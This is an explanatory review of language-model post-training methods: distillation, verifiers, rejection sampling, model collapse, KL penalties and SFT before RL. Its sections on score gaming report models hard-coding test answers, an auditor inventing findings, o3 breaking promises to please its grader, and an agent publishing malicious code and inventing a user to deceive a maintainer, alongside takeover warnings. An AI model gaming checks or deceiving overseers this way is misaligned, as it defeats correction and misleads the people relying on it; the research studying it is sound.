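In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student only on problems that were hard for it. From 8,000 candidates, they kept 1,034 that it solved at most three times in four, and used 904 of them for training. The student's divergence from the teacher kept falling during training, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell too, by 7 to 13 points in most of the main runs. Eight different set-ups all showed a decline on the tests used. If the set-ups were independent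 and equally likely to help or harm, this would happen by chance less than once in 100 times.

The same training code raised a much weaker student's score on 1,319 school mathematics problems from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

The direction of the main result is more convincing than its size. The test had only 30 problems, and the untrained student scored 46.7 per cent in one run and 40.0 in two others. Three runs of one set-up that differed only in their random seed changed accuracy by −20.0, −6.7 and 0 points. Two of the trained students each solved one more problem on the 2025 edition of the competition. All the set-ups were tested on the same 30 problems, so their results weren't independent. The study never trained the main student on a normal mix of easy and hard problems, which would have been the most direct test of its explanation. The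 result is a good reason to check accuracy during training, but weak evidence that hard problems are harmful in general.

### Using less of each attempt

The simplest repair is to have the student write only the first part of each answer. In *Less is More*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report that this gives better results than full rollouts with much less computation. Later tests of their method with a limit of 100 tokens were less favourable. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) reports that accuracy on mathematics problems stopped improving after about 50 training steps and ended 6.6 points below that of full rollouts. Wang and colleagues also found that students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters did worse with the limit than with full-length training, while one with 8 billion did equally well.

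With a short limit, the student rarely receives feedback on when to stop. By the end of the mathematics comparison, answers from students trained on 100 tokens had grown to about 20,000 tokens, and 57 per cent reached the maximum length. With full rollouts, answers averaged about 10,000 tokens and 20 per cent reached the maximum. Cutting at random points avoids this problem because every position, including the end of the answer, still has some chance of being used. Giving more weight to rarely kept positions makes late tokens count as much, on average, as they would in full rollouts. This version's final score was within a point of that for full rollouts.

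Xu and colleagues found that a longer limit worked better. They tried limits from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, and the best, 4,096, raised the student's average from 41.2 with full rollouts to 45.5. The right length depends on the student and teacher. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that longer rollouts harmed a student whose predictions overlapped little with the teacher's. Stored attempts by the untrained student often worked better than fresh ones, partly because they were shorter. The stored attempts also worked better than text written by the teacher, so the student's own text was useful even when it was out of date.

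In *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) look for the point in each attempt where the teacher stops distinguishing between the student's options, rather than setting one limit for all attempts. At every step, they take the student's most probable tokens and measure the gap between the two that the teacher scores highest. They average this gap over each sentence and cut the attempt where a statistical test finds a lasting drop. Cutting at random points gave a smaller gain.

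A teacher's feedback late in an answer can be poor for different reasons. Liu and colleagues, using a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, found that the feedback varied less towards the end of an answer. Fu and colleagues, using two 7-billion-parameter models, found more extreme values there. A rule that flags only large disagreements would catch the second problem but miss the first.

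If an answer key is available, the trainer can also discard whole attempts. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li et al., 2026) averages the signal over each attempt, then drops correct attempts with a negative average and wrong attempts with a positive one. Training on these would make the correct attempts less likely and the wrong ones more likely. The method uses probabilities that the software has already computed, so it adds almost no computation.

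### Changing the text, the comparison or the teacher

Cutting an attempt removes bad advice but doesn't show the student how to recover. Xu and colleagues let the teacher take over briefly, much as experts do in the methods for software agents. A takeover begins when the teacher's most probable next token is a word such as "Wait" or "However" and no such word is among the student's five most probable tokens. The teacher writes that word and three short paragraphs, then the student continues. The attempt ends after the second takeover.

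In a preliminary test on 128 problems, early takeovers raised accuracy from 27.7 to 42.0 per cent, while takeovers of the same length at later points raised it to only 34.0 or 29.5 per cent. Replacing just one word at each of these points raised accuracy to 35.0 per cent.

In full training, the student scored 46.3 with one takeover per attempt. It scored 43.5 when attempts stopped at the same point without any text from the teacher, so the demonstration itself helped. But stopping there did worse than stopping at the fixed limit of 4,096 tokens. The best version, with two takeovers, beat the fixed limit by only 1.5 points, and four takeovers did worse than one. The fixed limit therefore gave most of the improvement over standard distillation without any takeovers.

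Jiang, Xu and colleagues go further and have the teacher rewrite the whole attempt, keeping the parts that work. The student then trains on the rewritten text. In their tests, this beat both standard distillation and GRPO on average. But when Xu and colleagues tried the method with other models, the student averaged 30.7, compared with 41.2 for standard distillation. They noticed that many rewritten solutions read like edited text rather than like someone working through a problem. The two studies used different students and teachers, so the method may be sensitive to the models and the prompt. Rewriting also removes part of the reason for training on the student's text, because the student won't have a corrected draft when it works alone.

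*Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes a smaller change by sampling from a blend of the two policies, which favours tokens that are reasonably probable under both models. This resembles the mixing of expert and learner in DAgger, except that the policies are blended at every token instead of one or the other being used.

Fu and colleagues change how the student is compared with the teacher. At each step, they take the teacher's K most probable tokens, rescale both models' probabilities to sum to 1 within this set, and compute the reverse KL divergence between the rescaled distributions. In the earlier example with K = 2, the set contains "but" and "and". The update now shifts probability from "and" to "but", even if the student wrote "so". Fu and colleagues also avoid very improbable tokens when sampling the student's answers.

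The headline gain of 19.8 per cent is relative. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose 6.9 points, from 34.8 to 41.7, in a run that alternated mathematics with a household simulation. Four of those points come from AIME 2024, where the student solved ten problems instead of four. In a run on mathematics alone, the average rose from 36.4 to 41.7, but excluding the mismatched special tokens from the standard method was enough to reach 40.7. Anyone whose two models split text differently should therefore deal with the mismatched tokens first. The top-K comparison can't correct the teacher's scores when the student's text has made the teacher's predictions unreliable too.

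Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead prepare the teacher for this kind of text. They cut student attempts at random points and use reinforcement learning to train the teacher to finish them correctly, then freeze the teacher and run standard distillation. The Qwen3-4B teacher's accuracy when given the first 90 per cent of an attempt rose from 22.4 to 47.7 per cent. Its accuracy when solving problems from scratch fell from 61.0 to 54.4, but its student improved from 31.5 to 35.3. A teacher with the same amount of extra training on whole problems produced a student that scored 32.0, so most of the gain came from training the teacher on the student's text.

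For the other two pairs of models, the student gained 3.0 and 0.8 points. The smallest gain could be noise, since each figure comes from one training run. Training the teacher also takes a lot of effort, and the study doesn't show whether putting that effort into reinforcement learning for the student would have helped more.

The table compares the repairs. The scores are averages on mathematics benchmarks and are comparable only within a row, because the models and tests differ between rows.

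| Repair | Tested by | What it needs | Standard distillation | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 4,096 tokens | Xu and colleagues | nothing extra | 41.2 | 45.5 |
| Cut where the teacher's preferences flatten | Liu and colleagues | the teacher's ranking of several tokens | 36.8 | 40.1 |
| Drop attempts with contradictory scores | Gan and colleagues | an answer key | 40.7 | 45.9 |
| Brief takeovers | Xu and colleagues | the teacher running while the student writes | 41.2 | 47.0 |
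| Rewrite the attempt | Jiang, Xu and colleagues | a second text for every attempt | 35.8 | 37.9 |
| Compare the teacher's top tokens | Fu and colleagues | several probabilities per step | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Retrain the teacher | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | an answer key and reinforcement learning | 31.5 | 35.3 |

### How much of an attempt to train on

When an answer key is available, a sensible rule is to train on correct attempts in full and on only the beginning of wrong ones. Wang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model, using the first 100 tokens of wrong attempts. The model averaged 64.9 on three competitions, compared with 62.6 for standard self-distillation. They also used forward KL on correct attempts and reverse KL on wrong ones, which accounts for part of the gain. With those divergences unchanged, shortening every attempt or none of them gave lower scores.

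When there is no answer key, a limit of a few thousand tokens is a reasonable starting point for students that write answers of ordinary length. Some attempts should still run to the end so that the student learns to finish. The 100-token limit that worked for wrong attempts is too short in general.

A trainer who has test problems with known answers can also measure the useful length for a particular pair of models. The trainer cuts a sample of student attempts at several points and has both models finish them from each point. Feedback is worth using up to the point where the teacher no longer succeeds clearly more often than the student. Both models need to finish wrong attempts, because the student's overall accuracy doesn't show how often it would succeed when continuing an attempt that has already failed once. If the teacher has little lead even near the beginning, a shorter limit won't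 help much, and the trainer needs a better-matched teacher or a different source of feedback.

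## Checking whether the learner's attempts are scored correctly

A learner can improve by practising without a teacher's advice if something scores its finished attempts. The score is then its only guide to what is good, so scoring errors teach it the wrong things.

### How practice can help without new information

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. They could use the comparisons directly to make the preferred answers more likely, but they usually train a reward model on them, then let the language model write its own answers and learn from the reward model's scores. The second method works better. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, because the reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons, and the language model's own samples add none.

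Under ideal conditions, they prove, the detour makes no difference. The usual model of comparisons puts the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r is the reward. Direct methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation) replace r with the log probability that the policy gives to the whole answer, usually measured relative to the starting model. If the possible reward models and the possible policies match one to one in this way, and training finds the best of each, both routes lead to the same policy.

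The experiments came out differently. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser for both routes. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

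They then tested possible explanations for the advantage of online training. Both versions carried the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, which suggests that online training didn't win by staying closer to it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the result, so the advantage probably didn't come from extra, redundant samples making the optimisation easier. Reward models might make better use of varied comparisons, but online training still improved a directly trained model when all the comparisons came from a single source. Reward models did cope better with unfamiliar answers, but they were also better at judging familiar ones, and that difference needed explaining too.

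The remaining explanation is that judging an attempt is often simpler to learn than producing one. Suppose a maze has 200 junctions with two exits each. A policy has to specify an exit at every junction, so there are 2²⁰⁰ candidate policies, a number whose natural logarithm is about 139. Judging a route only requires knowing that it must reach the goal without crossing a wall. If the learner has to pick this rule from 1,000 candidates, the logarithm is only 6.9. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the logarithm, so learning the rule takes about a twentieth as many. The learner can then find a route by trial and error, which takes computation but no more examples.

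Judging a summary seems to be easier than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one did no better. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if judging were as hard as producing, and tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, online training gained about one percentage point. When the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, it gained nothing. Judging by that score requires knowing the reference summaries, and anyone who knows them can write them out. Further direct training still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the model hadn't reached its ceiling.

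These tests could have refuted the explanation, but they cover only one task and one family of models. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against it than against the other explanations. The puzzle also applies only to judges learned from the same data as the policy. A test suite, by contrast, can show that a new program crashes, which no demonstration could have shown.

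### From proof checkers to the model's own vote

A proof checker is the strongest common verifier. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal system, so wrong proofs practically never pass. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician intended. Software tests are weaker because they cover only the inputs that somebody included.

Scoring against an answer key checks only a solution's final answer. This matters more when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of a set of problems properly and guesses the rest. With four options per question, a quarter of the guesses are right, so only 31 per cent of the solutions marked correct are sound. If the answer is instead a number that a guess gets right once in 100 times, 92 per cent of the solutions marked correct are sound.

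Trainers score essays and advice with a reward model or with another language model acting as a judge. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes post-training as many rounds in which the model writes new answers, a reward model or judge scores them, and the trainer updates the model. One recent run it cites used more than 100 million rollouts, and at that scale rare scoring errors add up. If a scorer wrongly passed one attempt in 10,000, that run would contain more than 10,000 false successes.

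A reward model can also go out of date, because it learned from answers that earlier policies wrote and the current policy may write quite different ones. *RLAnything* (2026) reports that training the reward model alongside the policy improved the reward model's scoring and, in turn, the policy. The experiments covered computer use and household tasks in a text simulation.

The weakest verifier is the learner itself. The model answers a question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one. The right answer is therefore rewarded only if it is more common than any single wrong answer. Training then pushes the most common answer's share towards 100 per cent, so the model tends to become more reliable on questions where the right answer was already the most common, and worse on the rest.

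In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported large gains on mathematics problems from this kind of reward, without an answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, also found early gains, but performance collapsed with longer training. The easiest way for a model to earn full reward is to give the same answer to every question, whether or not it is correct. A trainer who uses the vote should therefore stop early, and keep some problems with known answers to decide when.

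Letting a model score its own answers gives even less control. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a 2-billion-parameter model rate each of its answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the reward. Each of the 60 runs used one of two wordings of the rating question, and all started from the same model and prompts. The resulting models were quite different. Some claimed human-like feelings, one wrote hyphenated nonsense, and another awarded its own answer "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls it a toy project, but it illustrates how much the result can depend on chance when the score has no outside reference.

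### Keeping only the successes

The simplest way to use a verifier is to discard failed attempts and clone the rest. Singh and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), under the name ReST-EM:

1. The model writes many solutions to each problem.
2. An answer key or test suite removes the failures.
3. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on the solutions that are left.
4. The improved model writes the solutions for the next round.

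On competition mathematics and programming problems, this worked better than fine-tuning on human-written solutions. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse. The method is still used under the name rejection sampling. Lambert lists it as one stage in training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

A short calculation shows how good the filter has to be. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, a the chance that a right attempt passes and b the chance that a wrong one does. If the retrained model exactly reproduces the mix of attempts that passed, its share of right attempts, p′, satisfies

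p′ / (1 − p′) = (a / b) · p / (1 − p).

Each round of training on the attempts that pass the filter multiplies the model's odds of being right by a/b, where a is the chance that a right attempt passes and b is the chance that a wrong one does. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a model that starts at 10 per cent goes to 50, then 90, then about 99 per cent. A filter that gets one attempt in ten wrong can therefore still produce a very accurate model, as long as its errors stay random. If a equals b, the model doesn't improve. If persuasive wrong answers pass more often than right ones, it gets worse with every round. If the model never solves a task, its odds stay at zero and it needs another source of help.

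An attempt can pass the filter and still be bad to learn from. Lauffer and colleagues' software agent became much worse when they trained it on attempts it had completed successfully by itself. A successful attempt can contain detours and repeated commands, and cloning the attempt makes the agent more likely to produce them.

### Training on everything

Suppose the trainer skips the filter and fine-tunes the model on all its own output. On average, nothing should happen. The expected update is

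Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Swamy and colleagues use this fact to analyse SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own answers. In one version, the model's own answers contribute nothing to the average update, and what remains is ordinary SFT.

Any one sample still differs from the average by chance, and these differences accumulate if each model learns only from the one before. Suppose ten demonstrations show a car passing a parked van, nine times on the left and once on the right. A learner copies these proportions and produces ten passes of its own, and the next learner trains on those. The chance that none of them is on the right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and once right-hand passes are gone, they can't return. If the chain continues, only one manoeuvre eventually survives, the left-hand pass with probability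 90 per cent and the right-hand pass with probability 10 per cent. The expected chance that two passes by the same learner differ falls by a tenth each round. With 10,000 passes per round, it would fall by only a ten-thousandth, so larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this process "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on encyclopedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated this over several generations. Rare content disappeared first, and later models wrote increasingly strange text. The decline was much smaller when each generation's training set included a tenth of the original data.

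Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) based their reply on that point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They argued that new synthetic text normally adds to existing data rather than replacing it. The effect is easy to calculate for a learner that estimates a single number, such as the average distance drivers keep from the kerb. Let σ² be the variance of one measurement and N the number of measurements per round.

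- If each round replaces the data, it adds a fresh error with variance σ²/N. After k rounds, the total is kσ²/N, which grows without limit.
- If each round adds to the data, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the pool, so it adds just σ²/(Nk²). The sum of 1/k² over all rounds is π²/6, so the total never exceeds 1.64 times the error after the first round.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same contrast for linear regression and found a similar pattern in small models of text, images and molecules. Keeping the data limits the damage, but the synthetic batches still add no information about the world.

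An outside check can do more because it adds information from elsewhere. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argued in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even an imperfect verifier can prevent collapse if it selects well enough, which agrees with the odds calculation above. In the van example, a check for collisions would stop bad passes from spreading. It wouldn't protect the right-hand pass, because both manoeuvres are safe and which one survives would still depend on chance. To keep both, a trainer has to retain the original demonstrations or check for variety as well as success.

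### How learners game their scores

The odds calculation assumed that the verifier's mistakes were random, but training reinforces any behaviour that reliably scores high. In OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the learner played a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in one place and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

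Suppose a coding model makes 1,000 attempts at a task. In 999 of them it tries to solve the task, and half of these genuine attempts pass the tests. In the other one, it writes a fake program that returns the expected outputs without doing the work, which always passes. If the model is trained on its passing attempts each round, and genuine attempts still pass half the time, the ratio of fake to genuine attempts doubles every round. After ten rounds, about half the attempts are fake, but the model appears to be improving because its pass rate has risen from 50 to 75 per cent.

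Current systems behave this way. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that models routinely write test answers directly into their code, train on test data or play down problems in their work. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained by reinforcement learning on four games, each with a deliberate loophole, often learned to exploit the loopholes. But in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, the researchers found it harder than expected to produce this behaviour with reinforcement learning. They suspect that their Qwen 3 models don't readily carry an exploit from one problem to another.

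Changing how the judge scores attempts can help. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation separately, but the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and made half the training cases harmless so that raising an alarm was sometimes wrong. The auditor's quality score rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of a much larger model, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 out of 100.

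Harmless cases, such as code without bugs, matter whenever a learner could otherwise score well by always giving the same kind of answer. If every training example contains a bug, a model that reports a bug every time gets full marks. A trainer can look for other loopholes by reading some of the highest-scoring attempts and marking them with a second method not used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the second score falls, the learner is probably exploiting a flaw in the training score.

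### Models that side with the grader

A learner can exploit a score without knowing that it is being scored, as the boat did. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on its conclusion. A reward-seeking model may not exploit the score. It might consider faking the tests, but write an honest program only because it thinks a grader would probably notice the fake.

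A model that pursues reward and one that pursues its developers' intent behave identically whenever the grader rewards that intent. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by changing what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

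They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. When the later model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, so most of its response came from learning that the grader valued honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, even on style choices such as the type of quotation marks. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little, which makes it less likely that the later models simply absorbed the documents better.

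In a second experiment, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 results don't show how released models behave, because developers also give those models safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on a single model, so it is modest evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result.

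Variety in training may be part of the reason. A trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, can be reinforced in every environment. If a model trains for 1,000 steps spread over 100 environments, each local trick gets about 10 steps of reinforcement and reward-seeking gets up to 1,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can therefore overtake the local tricks even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could test the toy model's prediction on real training runs.

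Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to remove. Trainers usually remove an unwanted behavior by adding training cases in which it scores poorly, but a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward never scores poorly. If the trainer punishes it for a lie, it may learn only that this grader catches this kind of lie.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that part of his concern is that training rewards a high score instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent that published malicious code to complete a test, then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. *Paul Christiano*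 (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The experiments on o3 can't confirm his personal three-year forecast, but they do support the narrower claim that a model can learn to follow its grader against its developers' wishes.

### Does staying close to a demonstrator help?

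Trainers often try to limit gaming by penalising the learner for moving away from a trusted starting policy, π₀, which is usually a model trained on human text. The learner then maximises

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( R(y) / β ).

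*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. Behaviour with zero probability under the starting policy stays at zero, but any other behaviour can become common if its reward is high enough relative to β.

Suppose the starting model games the scoring in one of every 10,000 answers, and gamed answers get a score of 1 while honest ones get 0.6. The formula then gives these results.

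| β | Share of gamed answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 23% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% |

A strong penalty works here, but it also holds back honest improvements that were rare at the start.

Protection therefore depends on how improbable bad behaviour is under π₀. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that π₀ only imitates the people we trust. If a person would never send a threatening email, a learner that might send one is infinitely far from that person in KL divergence. But a careful imitator has only a finite record of the person's behaviour, so it can't rule the email out and gives it some small probability. The learner can then send the email while staying close to the imitator, even though this puts it infinitely far from the person.

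Cohen and colleagues prove that this is worst in new situations. Their argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight:

1. Take any program that fits the demonstrator's behaviour so far.
2. Build a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever maximises the reward.
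3. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the twin is only slightly longer, so the imitator gives it only slightly less weight.
4. The record can't count against the twin, because the two programs have made the same predictions up to now.

If the twin needs 20 more bits than the original, it keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) of the original's weight. A learner that waits for the event and follows the twin's plan from then on diverges from the imitator by at most 20 bits (13.9 nats). Over 10,000 tokens, that averages 0.0014 nats per token, which a trainer watching the average divergence might not notice. More demonstrations help little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

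The theorem is about an ideal imitator and a learner able to find the plan, and no present system is either. Cohen and colleagues checked part of it by fine-tuning a language model with Mixtral-8x7B as the imitator. The imitator did not readily rule out simple behaviour, and the learner exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. Short, supervised tasks also give a learner less chance to wait for a good time to act. The proof is therefore better read as a warning against relying on the penalty alone than as a prediction about current models.

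One response is a harsher penalty, such as the chi-squared term that Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed adding for learners that work from a fixed set of preferences. Always choosing an answer that had a probability of one in 10,000 gives a KL divergence of 9.2 and a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. The added term therefore discourages the learner much more strongly from using rare loopholes, but also from using rare good ideas.

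Cohen and colleagues suggest changing the imitator instead, so that it asks the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain. The rule would become "Don't do anything I mightn't do". This resembles ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot hands over control in unfamiliar states. It also requires an expert to be available, and the score was so important because there wasn't one. The imitator needs too much computation to run exactly, so nobody has tested the full version.

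### Demonstrations that carry bad habits

An anchor does not protect against behaviour that the demonstrations already contain. EleutherAI struggled to produce test-cheating with reinforcement learning, but after supervised fine-tuning, cheating generalised readily across coding problems in the GPT-OSS models and less readily in Qwen 3. A few demonstrations of cheating could therefore do more harm than a flawed score that the learner never exploits.

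Such habits can also survive when models learn from other models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes three lineages in which a trait passed down through ten generations. The share of answers that showed the trait fell from 56 to 21 per cent, compared with none of 300 answers from the original model. A measurement of the models' internal activity fell less and barely changed after the first generation. A trainer who screens only the text would therefore underestimate how much of the trait a model has inherited.

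## Using demonstrations when the learner rarely succeeds

A learner whose attempts all fail can't learn from their scores, even if the scores are perfectly reliable. Suppose a model tries a hard competition problem eight times and fails each time. Every attempt correctly scores 0, but the scores don't show which attempt came closest or what to try instead. To improve, the learner needs either an expert's help or a lucky success of its own.

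### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) makes the problem easy to see, because it judges each attempt only against other attempts at the same task. One training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, often eight.
2. A verifier gives each solution a reward R, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software turns each reward into an advantage, A = (R − group average) / (standard deviation within the group).
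4. The update makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those of solutions with a negative advantage less likely. A cap keeps any one update small.

If one solution in eight is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

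If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This is 57 per cent for p = 0.1, 7.7 per cent for p = 0.01 and 0.8 per cent for p = 0.001. At the lowest rate, eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems would produce about eight useful groups. Groups of 64 would raise the chance to 6.2 per cent but need eight times as many attempts.

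A trainer can check for this problem before starting. If 300 attempts at a task all fail, the success rate is probably below 1 per cent, and most groups of eight will be wasted.

### Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Some models can do without demonstrations. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, which had been trained only to continue text, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues have since extended, notes that this produced sophisticated step-by-step reasoning without any supervised reasoning data. The base model must already have solved some of the training problems, or it would have learned nothing from the rewards. R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the main model, DeepSeek-R1, the company fine-tuned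 the base model on a few thousand worked examples before using reinforcement learning.

SFT before reinforcement learning has since become the usual order. Jiang and colleagues consider SFT essential when the model doesn't know the task or can't produce enough successes efficiently. *ACLArena* (2026) gives an example from search tasks, where reinforcement learning without SFT first made the model produce fewer validly formatted outputs and run out of space more often.

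The benefit can be large for a model that starts with little relevant knowledge. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, fine-tuned two models on about 46,000 mathematical solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and then trained them with GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, earned a reward on about 60 per cent of its attempts when reinforcement learning began. Under two methods that mixed demonstrations into reinforcement learning from the start, the rate was near zero at first and never passed 30 per cent. The Llama model averaged 33.9 on five mathematics benchmarks after SFT and 43.7 after GRPO.

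SFT can raise a model's score while leaving it worse prepared for reinforcement learning. Suppose one version of a model always solves half the training problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem 30 per cent of the time. The first scores 50 per cent and the second 30. But GRPO can't improve the first version, because none of its groups of attempts at the same problem contains both successes and failures. With eight attempts per group, about 94 per cent of the second version's groups contain both.

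Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, saw something similar when they fine-tuned a model on one correct solution to each of 1,000 hard problems. SFT sharply reduced the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, and during reinforcement learning the entropy fell as low as 0.01. After about 100 steps, the model's pass@64, the share of problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts, began to fall. Limozin and colleagues saw no such collapse. They had 46 times as many demonstrations, and Setlur and colleagues say that avoiding the problem would take a much larger set.

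Researchers disagree on whether a better score after SFT leads to a better score after reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it may not. In one case reported in *PriFT* (2026), a version of SFT that gives more weight to tokens the model already assigns high probability started ahead of ordinary SFT, but lost much of its lead because it gained less from reinforcement learning. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that started reinforcement learning with higher scores generally stayed ahead.

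Both results are plausible, because a model can score higher by learning something new or by becoming more certain of what it already knew, and only new knowledge gives reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo et al., 2026) describes newer forms of SFT that deliberately leave some probability on alternatives to the demonstrated token. To choose between fine-tuned versions, a trainer can compare their average scores and also count how many of their groups of rollouts contain both successes and failures.

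### Starting from a partly solved problem

The expert can also do the first part of a task and leave the rest to the learner. In Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, a 2022 method, an existing policy acts first and hands over to the learner earlier as the learner improves. Lauffer and colleagues used the opposite order for software agents, with the student starting and the expert taking over to finish.

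Starting the learner partway through an expert demonstration can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs. Suppose a task works like a combination lock, with ten steps, four options at each step, and a reward only for the one correct combination. A learner that guesses from the beginning succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the expert sets the first nine steps, the learner needs about four attempts to find the last. It can then start one step earlier and find the ninth, and so on back to the first. The learner finds the whole combination in about 40 attempts, provided it remembers the steps it has already found.

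Setlur and colleagues apply the idea to language models in a method called PrefixRL:

1. For each hard problem, the base model writes solutions until one is correct.
2. The software cuts this solution at three random points, each between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through.
3. Each opening part, or prefix, is added to the problem, which gives three easier versions of it.
4. Reinforcement learning runs on these versions and on the original problem. The model learns only from the text it writes itself, not from the prefix.

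The "expert" demonstration here is usually one of the learner's own rare successes. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, finding one takes 10,000 attempts on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use that success for one update and then discard it, whereas PrefixRL reuses it throughout training.

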